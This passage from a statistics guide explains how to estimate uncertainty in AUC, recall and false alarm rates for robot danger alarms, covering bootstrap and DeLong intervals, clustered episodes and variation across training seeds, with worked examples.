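For an AUC of 0.95, Q₁ − A² is 0.0023 and Q₂ − A² is 0.0231. With 20 dangerous and 380 safe trips, the three terms in the numerator are 0.05, 0.04 and 8.77. Their sum divided by 7,600 is 0.00117, and the square root of that is 0.034. Other test sizes give:

| Dangerous trips | Safe trips | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 0.034 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
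| 20 | 38,000 | 0.034 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| 50 | 380 | 0.022 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| 200 | 380 | 0.011 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

Having a hundred times as many safe trips makes no visible difference to the standard error. The denominator and the last term of the numerator both grow in proportion to S, so S cancels and leaves about √(0.0231 ÷ D). *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) gives a simpler rule of thumb, that the variance (the square of the standard error) scales roughly with 1/D + 1/S. With 20 dangerous trips, that sum can't fall below 1/20.

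The intervals in the table are lopsided because they were calculated using log odds. The usual method, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give the robot an interval of 0.88 to 1.02, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. A better method converts the AUC to log odds, ln(A ÷ (1 − A)), builds a symmetric interval there and converts its ends back. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) compared such methods on simulated data in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*. With 20 cases in each class and a true AUC of about 0.9, three of the symmetric 95% intervals they tested contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time, while the log-odds interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

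Kottas and colleagues also propose a shortcut that computes a confidence interval from just the AUC and the total number of cases. It works for balanced tests, but its typical coverage fell below 80% when there were nine safe cases for every dangerous one. For the robot's 400 trips, the shortcut would give an interval of 0.93 to 0.97, which is far too narrow for a test with 20 dangerous trips.

### The same AUC with different standard errors

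Hanley and McNeil's formula is an approximation when it uses the exponential values of Q₁ and Q₂. Alarms with the same AUC and the same number of test trips can have quite different standard errors:

| Alarm with an AUC of 0.95, tested on 20 dangerous and 380 safe trips | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5% of safe trips score above every dangerous trip, the rest below | 0.011 |
| Alarm A (normal scores, equal spread) | 0.023 |
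| Alarm B (normal scores, twice the spread for dangerous trips) | 0.034 |
| Exponential approximation | 0.034 |
| 95% of dangerous trips score above every safe trip, the rest below | 0.049 |

In the last row, the AUC is the share of the 20 dangerous trips ranked at the top, so it is as uncertain as any percentage out of 20. In the first row, it depends only on the share of the 380 safe trips ranked at the top, so it is less uncertain. Alarm B's AUC is more uncertain than alarm A's because most of B's ranking mistakes come from a few dangerous trips with very low scores, and a test with 20 dangerous trips may include several such trips or none.

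For planning, the exponential value of 0.034 is a sensible middle value. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, use a more cautious upper limit on the standard error of about 1 ÷ (2√N), where N is the size of the smaller class. They required at least 150 cases in that class for their automatically generated prediction tasks, which keeps the standard error below about 0.04. For tasks written by clinical experts, where data were scarcer, they accepted 40 cases, which raises the limit to about 0.08. With 20 cases the limit is 0.11, but the standard error only comes near it when the ranking is close to chance.

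### Event counts and event rates

In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether rarity itself makes an AUC unreliable, or only the small number of events that usually comes with it. They started from the records of about 3.1 million patients with a mental health visit, 0.92% of whom harmed themselves within 90 days. From these records they generated artificial datasets of 5,000 to 1 million visits, with event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%, and repeated each setting 2,500 times.

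In every dataset they trained three kinds of prediction model and estimated the AUC by cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, until each tenth has been tested. They compared these estimates with each model's average AUC on 1.6 million new cases. Bias (the average error in one direction), variability and the coverage of the 95% intervals all depended on the size of the smaller class, and the event rate mattered only through its effect on that size. Recall likewise depended on the number of events and the false alarm rate on the number of non-events, while precision also depended on the event rate.

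By about 1,837 events, the bias had practically vanished and the intervals had the right coverage for all three kinds of model. The journal version of *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* gives a round figure of 1,000 events. A team testing a finished alarm doesn't need that many, because the simulation used the same events to both train and test the models, which had 149 input variables. Much of the trouble at small event counts came from training. With about 23 events, ordinary logistic regression learned almost nothing and had a true AUC of 0.53, whereas a version that limits the size of its weights reached 0.82.

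*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* tested existing medical models on samples with different numbers of events, which is closer to the robot team's situation. Once a sample had 50 events, the average bias of the c-index, a relative of the AUC for events that happen over time, was within 0.1%. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* also suggests a minimum of about 50 cases per class for a reasonable curve, though only from preliminary trials. But an estimate can be right on average and still be far off in any one test. With 50 dangerous trips, the interval for the robot's AUC would still run from 0.89 to 0.98.

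### Limits at one threshold

Recall is the percentage of dangerous episodes the alarm catches, so its uncertainty is easier to work out. At a false alarm rate of 25%, the robot's alarm catches 19 of the 20 dangerous trips in the test. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its recall runs from about 75% to 99.9%. If the true recall were 75%, the alarm would catch 19 or more of 20 trips only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99.9%, the alarm would miss at least one only about 2.5% of the time.

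At the stricter threshold, which has a 1% false alarm rate, the alarm catches 10 of 20 dangerous trips, and the interval for recall is 27% to 73%. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since four false alarms in 380 safe trips are compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.7%. Precision on the street was estimated at 4.8%, but it would be about 1% at the worst ends of both intervals and about 20% at the best ends.

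A test with few safe episodes cannot measure some false alarm rates. With 50 safe trips, the measured rate can be 0%, 2%, 4% and so on, but not 1%. Measuring a rate of 1% takes at least 100 safe trips, and even then, one false alarm in 100 trips gives a confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4%.

A count of zero also leaves room for a real risk. Suppose the alarm never sounds in 300 safe trips. If its true false alarm rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, but not rates below that. This gives a handy rule:

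upper limit after zero events in n episodes ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 1% limit is one-sided, and a two-sided 95% interval would end at 1.2%. The team would need about 6,000 safe trips without a false alarm to support a false alarm rate of 1 in 2,000, and about 300 dangerous trips without a miss to support a recall of 99%. An alarm that caught all 20 dangerous trips in the team's test could still miss 14% of dangerous trips in the long run.

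### Two ways to calculate an interval from the scores

After the test, the team can use the actual scores instead of assuming exponential distributions. The most common method comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It computes the share of safe episodes that each dangerous episode outscores, and the share of dangerous episodes that outscore each safe episode, counting ties as half.

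In the hand-drawn example with eight trips, the three dangerous trips get 1, 0.8 and 0.7. The five safe trips get 1/3, 5/6, 1, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.83, the AUC. The squared standard error is

(variance of the dangerous shares ÷ D) + (variance of the safe shares ÷ S)

The two variances are 0.0233 and 0.0833, so the sum is 0.0233 ÷ 3 + 0.0833 ÷ 5 = 0.0244, and the standard error is 0.16. A symmetric interval would run from 0.53 to 1.14, which is impossible because an AUC cannot exceed 1. We can draw a curve from eight trips, but it gives very little information about the alarm.

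With few dangerous episodes, the variance of their shares is a rough estimate. *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance* (Cleves, 2002) compared the DeLong method, Hanley and McNeil's method and an older one on simulated scores. All three came close to the true spread when scores were continuous and each class had at least 25 to 30 cases. In smaller samples they tended to understate it, especially when the two classes were far apart. The robot's test has 20 dangerous trips and a high AUC, so its DeLong interval may well be too narrow.

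The bootstrap is a more flexible method that also works for average precision, partial AUC or any other measure. A computer draws 20 trips from the 20 dangerous ones, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the 380 safe trips and calculates the AUC of this new set. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the AUCs form the interval, which can't extend beyond 1.

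The bootstrap fails at the extremes. If the alarm caught all 20 dangerous trips, every resampled set would have a recall of 100%, and the bootstrap interval would have no width. Minus and colleagues warn against the standard bootstrap for measures close to 0 or 1, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is a safer choice for recall there. Resampling also can't produce a danger that never occurred in the test, so if no trip took place on ice, the interval doesn't include uncertainty about how the alarm performs on ice.

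### When episodes are related

In their basic form, both methods treat the episodes as independent. Suppose the robot's 20 dangerous trips happened at only five junctions, four at each. If a hedge blocks the view at one junction, the alarm will probably miss all four trips there. These 20 trips therefore provide less information about the alarm than 20 unrelated trips would.

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, measured how much this matters. They studied a blood test for a pig virus, using 364 samples from 72 pigs, and simulated similar data with 100 animals and six samples each. They compared the ordinary bootstrap, which draws single samples, with a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole animals with all their samples.

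| Share of the variation that lies between animals | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of cluster 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% to 95% | 94% to 95% |
| 45% | 74% to 82% | 94% to 95% |
| 98% | 55% to 65% | 94% |

When samples from the same animal were very similar, an ordinary 95% interval missed the true AUC more than a third of the time. The cluster bootstrap lost almost no precision when the samples were nearly independent. Pang and colleagues also tried resampling animals first and then samples within each animal. This was also safe, but the intervals were wider than necessary when the samples had little in common. On the real pig data, the ordinary and cluster intervals were almost identical, so ignoring the clusters does not always do damage, but a team can't know that without checking.

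The smallest unit to resample is the whole episode, with all its time steps. If several episodes share a junction, a task or an attack template, the team should resample those groups. The choice also depends on the claim. If the test uses ten tasks, resampling episodes within each task shows how the AUC might vary on those same tasks. To see how it might vary with ten other tasks of the same general kind, the team should resample the tasks themselves. Five junctions are too few for the cluster bootstrap to be reliable, so the team should instead report that the test covered only five places.

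### Comparing two alarms on the same episodes

Suppose the team wants to know whether a rival alarm is better than its own. If it tests them on different trips, one alarm may win because its trips were easier. When both alarms score the same recorded trips, an unusually hard trip tends to lower both AUCs, and much of that luck cancels out in the difference. With r for the correlation between the two AUC estimates,

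(standard error of the difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

If each alarm's AUC has a standard error of 0.034, the difference between the two AUCs has a standard error of 0.048 when the alarms are tested on separate trips, where the correlation r between the AUCs is 0. If they are tested on the same trips and r is 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.026. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provides a table for estimating r from the correlation between the two alarms' scores.

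DeLong and colleagues calculate the standard error of the difference between two AUCs directly from the data when both alarms are tested on the same trips. In the example with eight trips, suppose a second alarm gives the same scores as the first, except that it gives one safe trip 0.5 instead of 0.7. Its AUC is 13.5/15, or 0.90, which is 0.07 higher than the first alarm's. Subtracting the first alarm's shares from the second's gives 0, 0.2 and 0 for the dangerous trips, and 1/3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 for the safe ones. Applying the variance formula to these differences gives a standard error of 0.09. Treating the two AUCs as results from separate tests would give 0.20.

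Comparing alarms tested on separate sets of cases takes large samples. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study needs 228 dangerous and 228 safe cases per alarm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The robot's AUC of 0.95 is therefore only weak evidence that its alarm is better than one from another team's paper with an AUC of 0.90, based on another 20 dangerous trips. When two alarms are tested on the same trips, their AUC intervals can overlap even though one alarm is clearly better, so the team should report an interval for the difference in AUC.

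Two alarms can be tested on the same episodes only if neither intervenes during the recording. If one alarm stops the robot, we can't know how the other would have scored the rest of the trip.

### Nineteen attempts at a stove

The AUC of 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, comes from a small test on real hardware in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. A robot arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. It failed 11 times and succeeded 8 times, so the AUC is based on 88 pairs of one failure and one success, and the safe episodes are the smaller class. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.09 for these counts, which fits the width of the published interval.

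At its threshold, the alarm caught 8 of the 11 failures and sounded on 1 of the 8 successes. The 95% intervals, 39% to 94% for recall and 0.3% to 53% for the false alarm rate, are too wide for a user to plan around either rate.

The interval for the AUC excludes 0.5, but the evidence for a real signal is weaker than the interval suggests. The researchers specified several candidate alarms before fitting them, then singled out the one that did best on the 19 attempts. Three others on the same task had AUCs of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.74, all with intervals that included 0.5. When the best of several candidates is selected this way, part of its lead is usually luck, and an interval calculated for that candidate alone doesn't account for this.

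The researchers argue that more attempts would not have helped their main alarms. When they refitted the alarms on 6, 10 or 14 of the attempts, the AUC did not rise with the number of attempts. They blame the recordings instead, because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little failure to detect. That may explain why the AUCs were low, but more attempts would still have narrowed the intervals. The results also moved by about 0.1 from one random draw of attempts to the next, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement.

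### Adding dangerous episodes by design

The same study got a much more precise result in simulation, because the researchers could make failures happen. Their policy was very good at the simulated tasks, so the researchers moved and rotated the objects until 30% of attempts failed. The test had 77 failures and 88 successes, and the alarm's AUC was 0.991, with an interval from 0.980 to 1.000.

The delivery robot's team could do something similar by staging 180 more dangerous trips, for instance with a dummy that rolls into the road. If the staged trips are just like the natural ones, the results at the 1% false alarm rate change as follows:

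| Measure | 20 dangerous, 380 safe | 200 dangerous, 380 safe |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (standard error) | 0.95 (0.034) | 0.95 (0.011) |
| Recall (95% interval) | 50% (27% to 73%) | 50% (43% to 57%) |
| False alarm rate (95% interval) | 1% (0.3% to 2.7%) | 1% (0.3% to 2.7%) |
| Precision in the test (10 of 14 alarms, then 100 of 104) | 71% | 96% |
| F1 in the test | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Precision recalculated for the street, at a false alarm rate of exactly 1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

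Adding dangerous events while keeping the same safe trips makes the estimates of AUC and recall less uncertain without changing their expected values. The estimate of the false alarm rate doesn't improve, because it depends only on the safe trips. Precision, F1 and average precision rise with the prevalence of dangerous events, so the team has to recalculate them for the prevalence on the street.

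*Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* contains an example of this rise. It tests models that warn people with diabetes of dangerously low blood sugar, which occurred in about 4% of cases. On a subset with equal numbers of both classes, recall stayed the same, but F1 and the precision-recall area rose markedly for every model. The paper presents this as a sign that the models' decision boundaries are robust, but balancing the classes would raise both measures for almost any model. Discarding safe cases to balance a test also adds no information about the dangerous ones, which would require more dangerous cases.

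Staged danger may also be easier to detect than natural danger. Suppose the alarm has an AUC of 0.99 on the 180 dummy trips and 0.95 on the 20 natural ones. The combined AUC is 0.986, with a standard error of about 0.006, but dummy trips make up nine tenths of that average. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem, although the result for natural danger is then based on only 20 trips again.

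The way a team collects extra episodes can also distort the results. If it simulates ten variations of each of 20 natural dangerous trips, it has 200 trips, but the bootstrap should resample them as 20 groups. If the team looks for new dangerous trips only among those where the alarm sounded, the test will leave out the ones the alarm missed, and the alarm's recall will look almost perfect.

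## Measuring variation across training seeds and test episodes

The delivery robot's test included only 20 dangerous trips, which limits how precisely the team can measure the tested alarm's performance. If the team also claims that its training method produces good alarms, it has to find out how much the result would change with a new training seed. It can't learn this from more trips with the same trained robot, because they would all use the same training seed.

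### Four sources of variation

A robot's results can vary for four reasons:

- Training seed: some seeds produce a robot that drives more safely everywhere.
- Scenario: some routes are harder for every robot.
- Interaction between seed and scenario: one robot may struggle with cyclists and another with parked vans, even if both are equally safe on average.
- Repetition: the same robot may cross a junction safely once and crash there the next time, because of sensor noise or random choices in its policy.

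Reveron-Fonseca combines them in a formula from the statistics of exam scores. If s seeds each run the same m scenarios r times, then

variance of the mean score = seed variance ÷ s + interaction variance ÷ (s × m) + repetition variance ÷ (s × m × r) + scenario variance ÷ m

The square root of this sum is the standard error. The first term shrinks only with more seeds, and the last only with more scenarios. The last term matters for claims about new scenarios. When two methods run on the same scenarios, a hard scenario lowers both scores, so the last term cancels in their difference.

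### More seeds or more trips

Suppose a training method produces robots with an average collision rate of 1%, the rate in the baseline's test, and their true rates vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Every trip follows a new random route, so the other three sources of variation combine into the randomness of a yes-or-no outcome, which has a variance of 1 × 99 = 99 squared percentage points per trip. The team can run at most 10,000 trips.

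| Design | Variance from seeds | Variance from trips | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds, 2,000 trips each | 0.5² ÷ 5 = 0.0500 | 99 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0099 | 0.24 |
| 50 seeds, 200 trips each | 0.5² ÷ 50 = 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 0.12 |
| Either design, treating all trips as independent | ignored | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

Treating the trips as independent gives the same standard error for both designs, and understates it by more than half when there are five seeds. Even a million trips with the same five robots would only reduce the standard error to 0.22 points.

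The better design also depends on prices. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

trips per seed = √[(trip variance ÷ seed variance) × (cost of a training run ÷ cost of a trip)]

Here the first ratio is 99 ÷ 0.25 = 396. The best number of trips per seed is about 200 if a training run takes as many resources as 100 trips, and about 2,000 if it takes as many as 10,000. A team whose training runs take a lot of resources may therefore be right to use few seeds, as long as it reports the larger standard error.

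After the test, the team can calculate the standard error without knowing the separate variances. It calculates one collision rate per seed, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of seeds. With 50 robots and 200 trips each, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.86 points, and dividing that by √50 gives 0.12 again. Real differences between robots explain only part of the 0.86, because chance variation over 200 trips would produce a standard deviation of 0.70 by itself. A standard deviation "across seeds" in a paper usually includes both real differences and chance variation.

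With few seeds, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so a 95% interval needs a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96. Student's t distribution gives 2.78 for five seeds and 4.30 for three. The design with five seeds would typically give an interval from 0.3% to 1.7%, while treating the trips as independent would give 0.8% to 1.2%.

The team's real collision test was much smaller, with five seeds, 200 trips per seed and four collisions in total. Four collisions are too few to tell whether one bad seed was responsible. If the robots from all five seeds were equally safe, one of them would still have three or more of the four collisions 14% of the time.

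### Separating the sources by replaying saved agents

Reveron-Fonseca measured the four sources in the grid world where small agents look for a ball. The study trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without, tested each on the same 64 maps, and then ran every saved agent three more times with new random draws.

Two replays of the same agent on the same map can differ only through repetition. If one agent beats another by more on some maps than on others, beyond what the replays explain, the excess is interaction. The remaining differences between the agents' overall averages come from the seeds. For the agents without memory, the results were:

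| Source | Variance per episode | Contribution to one agent's score on 64 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Interaction of seed and map | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Repetition | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |
| Map (for claims about new maps) | 0.0911 | 0.0014 |

In a single episode, the seed affects the result much less than chance does. After averaging over 64 maps, the seed matters more than chance, because averaging divides every variance except the seed's by 64. Variation between repetitions then explains 37% of the differences between agents on these maps. The figure is 16% for the agents with memory and 25% for the gap between the two designs.

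Most of the variation in final success was therefore real, and more seeds were the remedy. The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gap and on how the researcher summarises each run. These are the seeds per design that would detect a true gap four times out of five, with both designs using the same seeds and each agent tested once:

| True gap | Final success rate | Yes/no verdict on whether the agent learned the task |
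|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 points | 43 | 369 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many seeds. The yes/no verdict needs so many because an agent passes only if it reaches a required success rate of at least 75% in two successive checks during training. In each check, the agent plays 32 maps once, so an agent near the limit passes or fails largely by luck. Differences between repeated tests of the same agent account for an estimated 76% of the variance in the verdict, but that estimate is uncertain because the interval for the seed variance includes zero. Testing each agent three more times would reduce the seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to 46. For the final success rate, the same extra testing would reduce the number of seeds by only two.

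Papers on alarms sometimes report similar pass-or-fail results, such as the number of seeds whose alarm reached 90% recall. With 20 dangerous trips, one trip can decide whether an alarm passes, so reporting each seed's recall is more informative.

Estimating the gap between the designs to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim concerns only these 64 maps, but 178 if it concerns maps in general. For the average success of the agents without memory on maps in general, no number of seeds gives that precision, because the map variance alone gives an interval of ±7.4 points. Getting below ±5 would take at least 140 maps. These values come from one simple task and very small networks, so other projects need to measure their own. They can start with a pilot of a few seeds, each replayed a few times.

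On a physical robot, nobody can replay an episode exactly. Cowling tested 12 pairs of blocks, and in each pair the same trained model ran twice on the same ten placements of the balls. The outcome changed between the two runs on 40 of 120 placements. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the pair's average success rate, about 44 would have changed, so knowing the placement barely helped to predict the result.

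Cowling then checked whether different seeds varied more than such draws would. For two of the four kinds of policy, they did not clearly do so. For a third, Diffusion Policy, the variance between models was three times what chance would produce, but repeat tests of the same model also varied more than expected, so drift between test days may explain part of it. For the fourth, SmolVLA, the recordings showed the cause, which a variance estimate alone would not have revealed. Four models trained on the same 200 demonstrations succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 episodes, and their arms never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 episodes. In the episodes where the arm did start, the seeds did not clearly differ.

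### How misleading a few seeds can be

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that researchers usually trained each method 3 to 10 times and often compared the averages without uncertainty intervals. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games, then drew small sets of runs to see how much the median score across games, the usual summary, varied from set to set.

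Agarwal and colleagues found that median scores varied enough across training runs to put some published rankings in doubt. One algorithm that had ranked below another was probably better. They estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs, far more than most groups could run. They recommended reporting an interval for every result and using the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, as a steadier summary than the median.

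*CRAX* gives newer figures for methods that must also respect a safety limit. Its researchers trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks. On average, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, about 40% with three, and about 22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that, and the researchers chose ten seeds for their main results. At ten seeds, the interval was still about 30% of the mean on the hardest tasks and 5% on the easiest.

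The averages don't show that, on two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher who stopped at three would have seen a falsely precise result, with nothing to reveal the problem. Adding seeds only until the interval is narrow would mean stopping too early in such cases, so it is safer to fix the number of seeds in advance.

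### Uncertainty about the mean and spread between runs

The standard error of a mean shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. The spread, which is how much single runs differ, does not, though it can be estimated more precisely with more runs. The standard error is needed for comparing two methods on average, but someone who will train one robot and put it on a pavement needs to know the spread.

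In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a task where the agent must swing up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed, scoring near zero. All of these runs fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the mean.

A simplified, invented version shows why. Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and 30 score 0:

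| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 560 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 488 to 632 |
| Mean plus or minus one standard deviation | 192 to 928 |
| Interquartile mean | 720 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 800 |

No run scores near 560. The interval for the mean is correct, but readers could take it to mean that every run scores about 500 to 600. The standard deviation describes a bell-shaped distribution well, but this one has two peaks. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, a statistical test found a clear departure from a bell shape in about two thirds of the cases. The interquartile mean is the worst summary here because it discards the lowest quarter of the runs. That makes it useful for comparing algorithms across many games, but a poor choice for safety, where the failed runs matter most.

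Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of scores, divided by the range of possible scores so that tasks can be compared. On the 21 tasks where all four algorithms they compared could reach a reasonable score, this measure averaged 29% for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four. They left out 27 other tasks because at least one algorithm failed in nearly every run, and runs that all fail have a small spread. A narrow range is therefore a good sign only if the scores are also high.

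Estimating percentiles takes many runs. With five seeds, the 5th and 95th percentiles are roughly the worst and best runs, and it is simpler to show all five results. An experiment with few seeds can also miss failures. If 30% of runs fail, as on the pendulum task, three runs will all succeed 34% of the time. If 10% fail, five runs will all succeed 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

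If ten alarms, each trained with a different seed, have an average AUC of 0.85, all ten could have an AUC of about 0.85, or seven could have 0.98 and three could be nearly useless at 0.55.

### One AUC per seed

The robot's team has five alarms, one from each seed. The team could pool all the scores and calculate one AUC, or calculate a separate AUC for each alarm. The pooled AUC can be badly wrong because the alarms may use different scales.

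Suppose one alarm scores two safe trips 0.1 and 0.2 and a dangerous trip 0.3, and another scores two safe trips 0.6 and 0.7 and a dangerous trip 0.9. Each alarm ranks its own trips perfectly, so each has an AUC of 1. In the pooled list, the dangerous trip at 0.3 scores lower than the safe trips at 0.6 and 0.7, so the pooled AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. The pooled AUC can also be too high. If one seed's robot has more dangerous trips and its alarm scores every trip higher, the pooled AUC rises because the scores identify the worse robot. Pooling busy and quiet routes had the same effect.

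When trips from five seeds are pooled, most of the AUC comes from comparing scores given by different alarms, which no user would do. If each seed supplied 4 of the 20 dangerous trips and 76 of the 380 safe ones, only 1,520 of the 7,600 pairs of a dangerous and a safe trip (20%) would compare two trips scored by the same alarm.

Researchers know this problem from cross-validation, where each part of the data is scored by a model trained on the rest. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, noted that papers and software packages calculated AUC across these parts in incompatible ways, usually without discussing it. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) explains that merging scores assumes the models are calibrated, so that a score of 0.7 means the same probability whichever model gave it, and that trained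 models rarely are.

According to *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), pooling tends to make the AUC too low, and averaging the separate AUCs removes that bias but gives unstable results on small datasets. However, *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* mentions preliminary experiments in which the two methods performed similarly. A team can easily calculate the AUC both ways, and a large difference between the two results is a sign that the scales differ.

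A test group that contains only one class has no AUC of its own to average. *Skill Profiling with Attributable Reasoning (SPAR)* (2026) tests whether a wearable sensor can tell expert boxers from novices by their punches. Each test group contains only experts or only novices, so the study has to compare scores from different models. It first converts every score to a percentile, the share of that model's training punches that score lower. Because a model is overconfident about punches it was trained on, the reference scores for those punches come from models that were not trained on the boxer who threw them.

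*Beyond validation loss* (2026), a paper on medical models, instead shifts and rescales each model's scores so that the scores for healthy cases have the same median and spread across models. Before this step, each model needed a different threshold to reach the same false alarm rate. The robot's team should likewise set a threshold for each alarm on its own calibration trips. A single threshold for all five could leave one alarm silent and make another sound constantly.

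If the team converted each alarm's scores to percentiles among its own safe trips, the pooled AUC would be close to the average of the five separate AUCs, weighted by each alarm's number of dangerous trips. The only problem with pooling would then be that it hides how much the five AUCs vary.

#### Testing five alarms on the same trips

Separate AUCs are imprecise because each seed has only 4 dangerous and 76 safe trips. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.08. It is better to have all five alarms score the same 400 recorded trips, which is possible as long as no alarm intervenes. Differences between their AUCs then come only from the alarms' training. To include the effect of the driving policy's seed, the team needs trips driven by robots from different seeds.

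Suppose the five alarms score the same trips and have AUCs of 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.91. The team can then report:

- the mean, 0.95
- the standard deviation between seeds, 0.023
- the lowest value, 0.91
- the recall and false alarm rate of each alarm at its own fixed threshold

The standard error from the seeds is 0.023 ÷ √5, or about 0.01, and the multiplier for five seeds gives an interval from 0.92 to 0.98. This interval describes what other seeds might achieve on these 400 trips. It doesn't describe performance on new trips, because all five alarms were tested on the same 20 dangerous trips. If all five miss the same pedestrian behind a hedge, averaging their results doesn't reduce that error.

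The worst alarm's AUC is 0.04 below the mean, but a single dangerous trip that falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.05. The team should therefore find out which trips caused the difference and test that alarm on new ones before calling it defective. If the seeds are interchangeable, an alarm trained with a sixth seed also has a one in six chance of scoring lower than the first five.

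### Resampling seeds and episodes

The bootstrap can cover both seeds and trips. When five alarms have scored the same trips, one round works like this:

1. Draw five alarms from the five, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Draw 20 dangerous and 380 safe trips in the same way, and use this one set of trips for all the drawn alarms.
3. Calculate the AUC of each drawn alarm on these trips and average the five values.

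After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Each round must use the same drawn trips for every alarm, because separate draws would treat a trip that all five alarms miss as five unrelated misses and make the interval too narrow.

If each seed has its own trips instead, the team can use the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole seeds with all their trips. It doesn't need to redraw trips within each seed, because the differences between the seeds' results already include the chance variation from their trips.

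This method gives too narrow an interval with three seeds. Suppose the team had only the alarms with AUCs of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.91, and resampled the alarms alone. The lowest one is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 rounds, or 3.7%, and so is the highest. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest result to the highest, 0.91 to 0.97. Three results drawn from a symmetric distribution all fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the mean only 75% of the time.

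Also resampling the trips widens the interval, but it adds no information about untrained seeds. Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs but good with ten. They resampled runs within each of 26 games, so ten seeds may not be enough for a single task.

With the t multiplier of 4.30, the interval for the same three alarms runs from 0.87 to 1.02. The upper end is impossible because ROC AUC cannot exceed 1, but the width better reflects how uncertain an estimate from three seeds is. With so few seeds, the clearest report lists every result and makes no claim about other seeds.

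### When one seed is enough

Seed variance matters for claims about a training method. But a company that copies one trained system onto every robot needs to know how safe that particular system is. If it runs all 10,000 test trips on that system, the standard error of 0.10 points is correct, and training 49 others would add no information about the one it deploys.

The cost of training can also force the choice, especially with large language models. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training such models on a few graphics processors, calculates how many seeds are needed to compare two methods. With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99. Verma stresses that this must be the standard deviation between separate training runs.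 The variation between stages of one run, or between test questions, cannot be used instead.

Reducing the variation can be more efficient than adding seeds, because the number of seeds needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. One of Verma's set-ups stored the model's weights with 4 bits each. Its standard deviation was a third of the usual value, which reduced the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. But an early claim that this set-up lost no quality was based on a single seed, and Verma withdrew it after applying the same calculation to past results.

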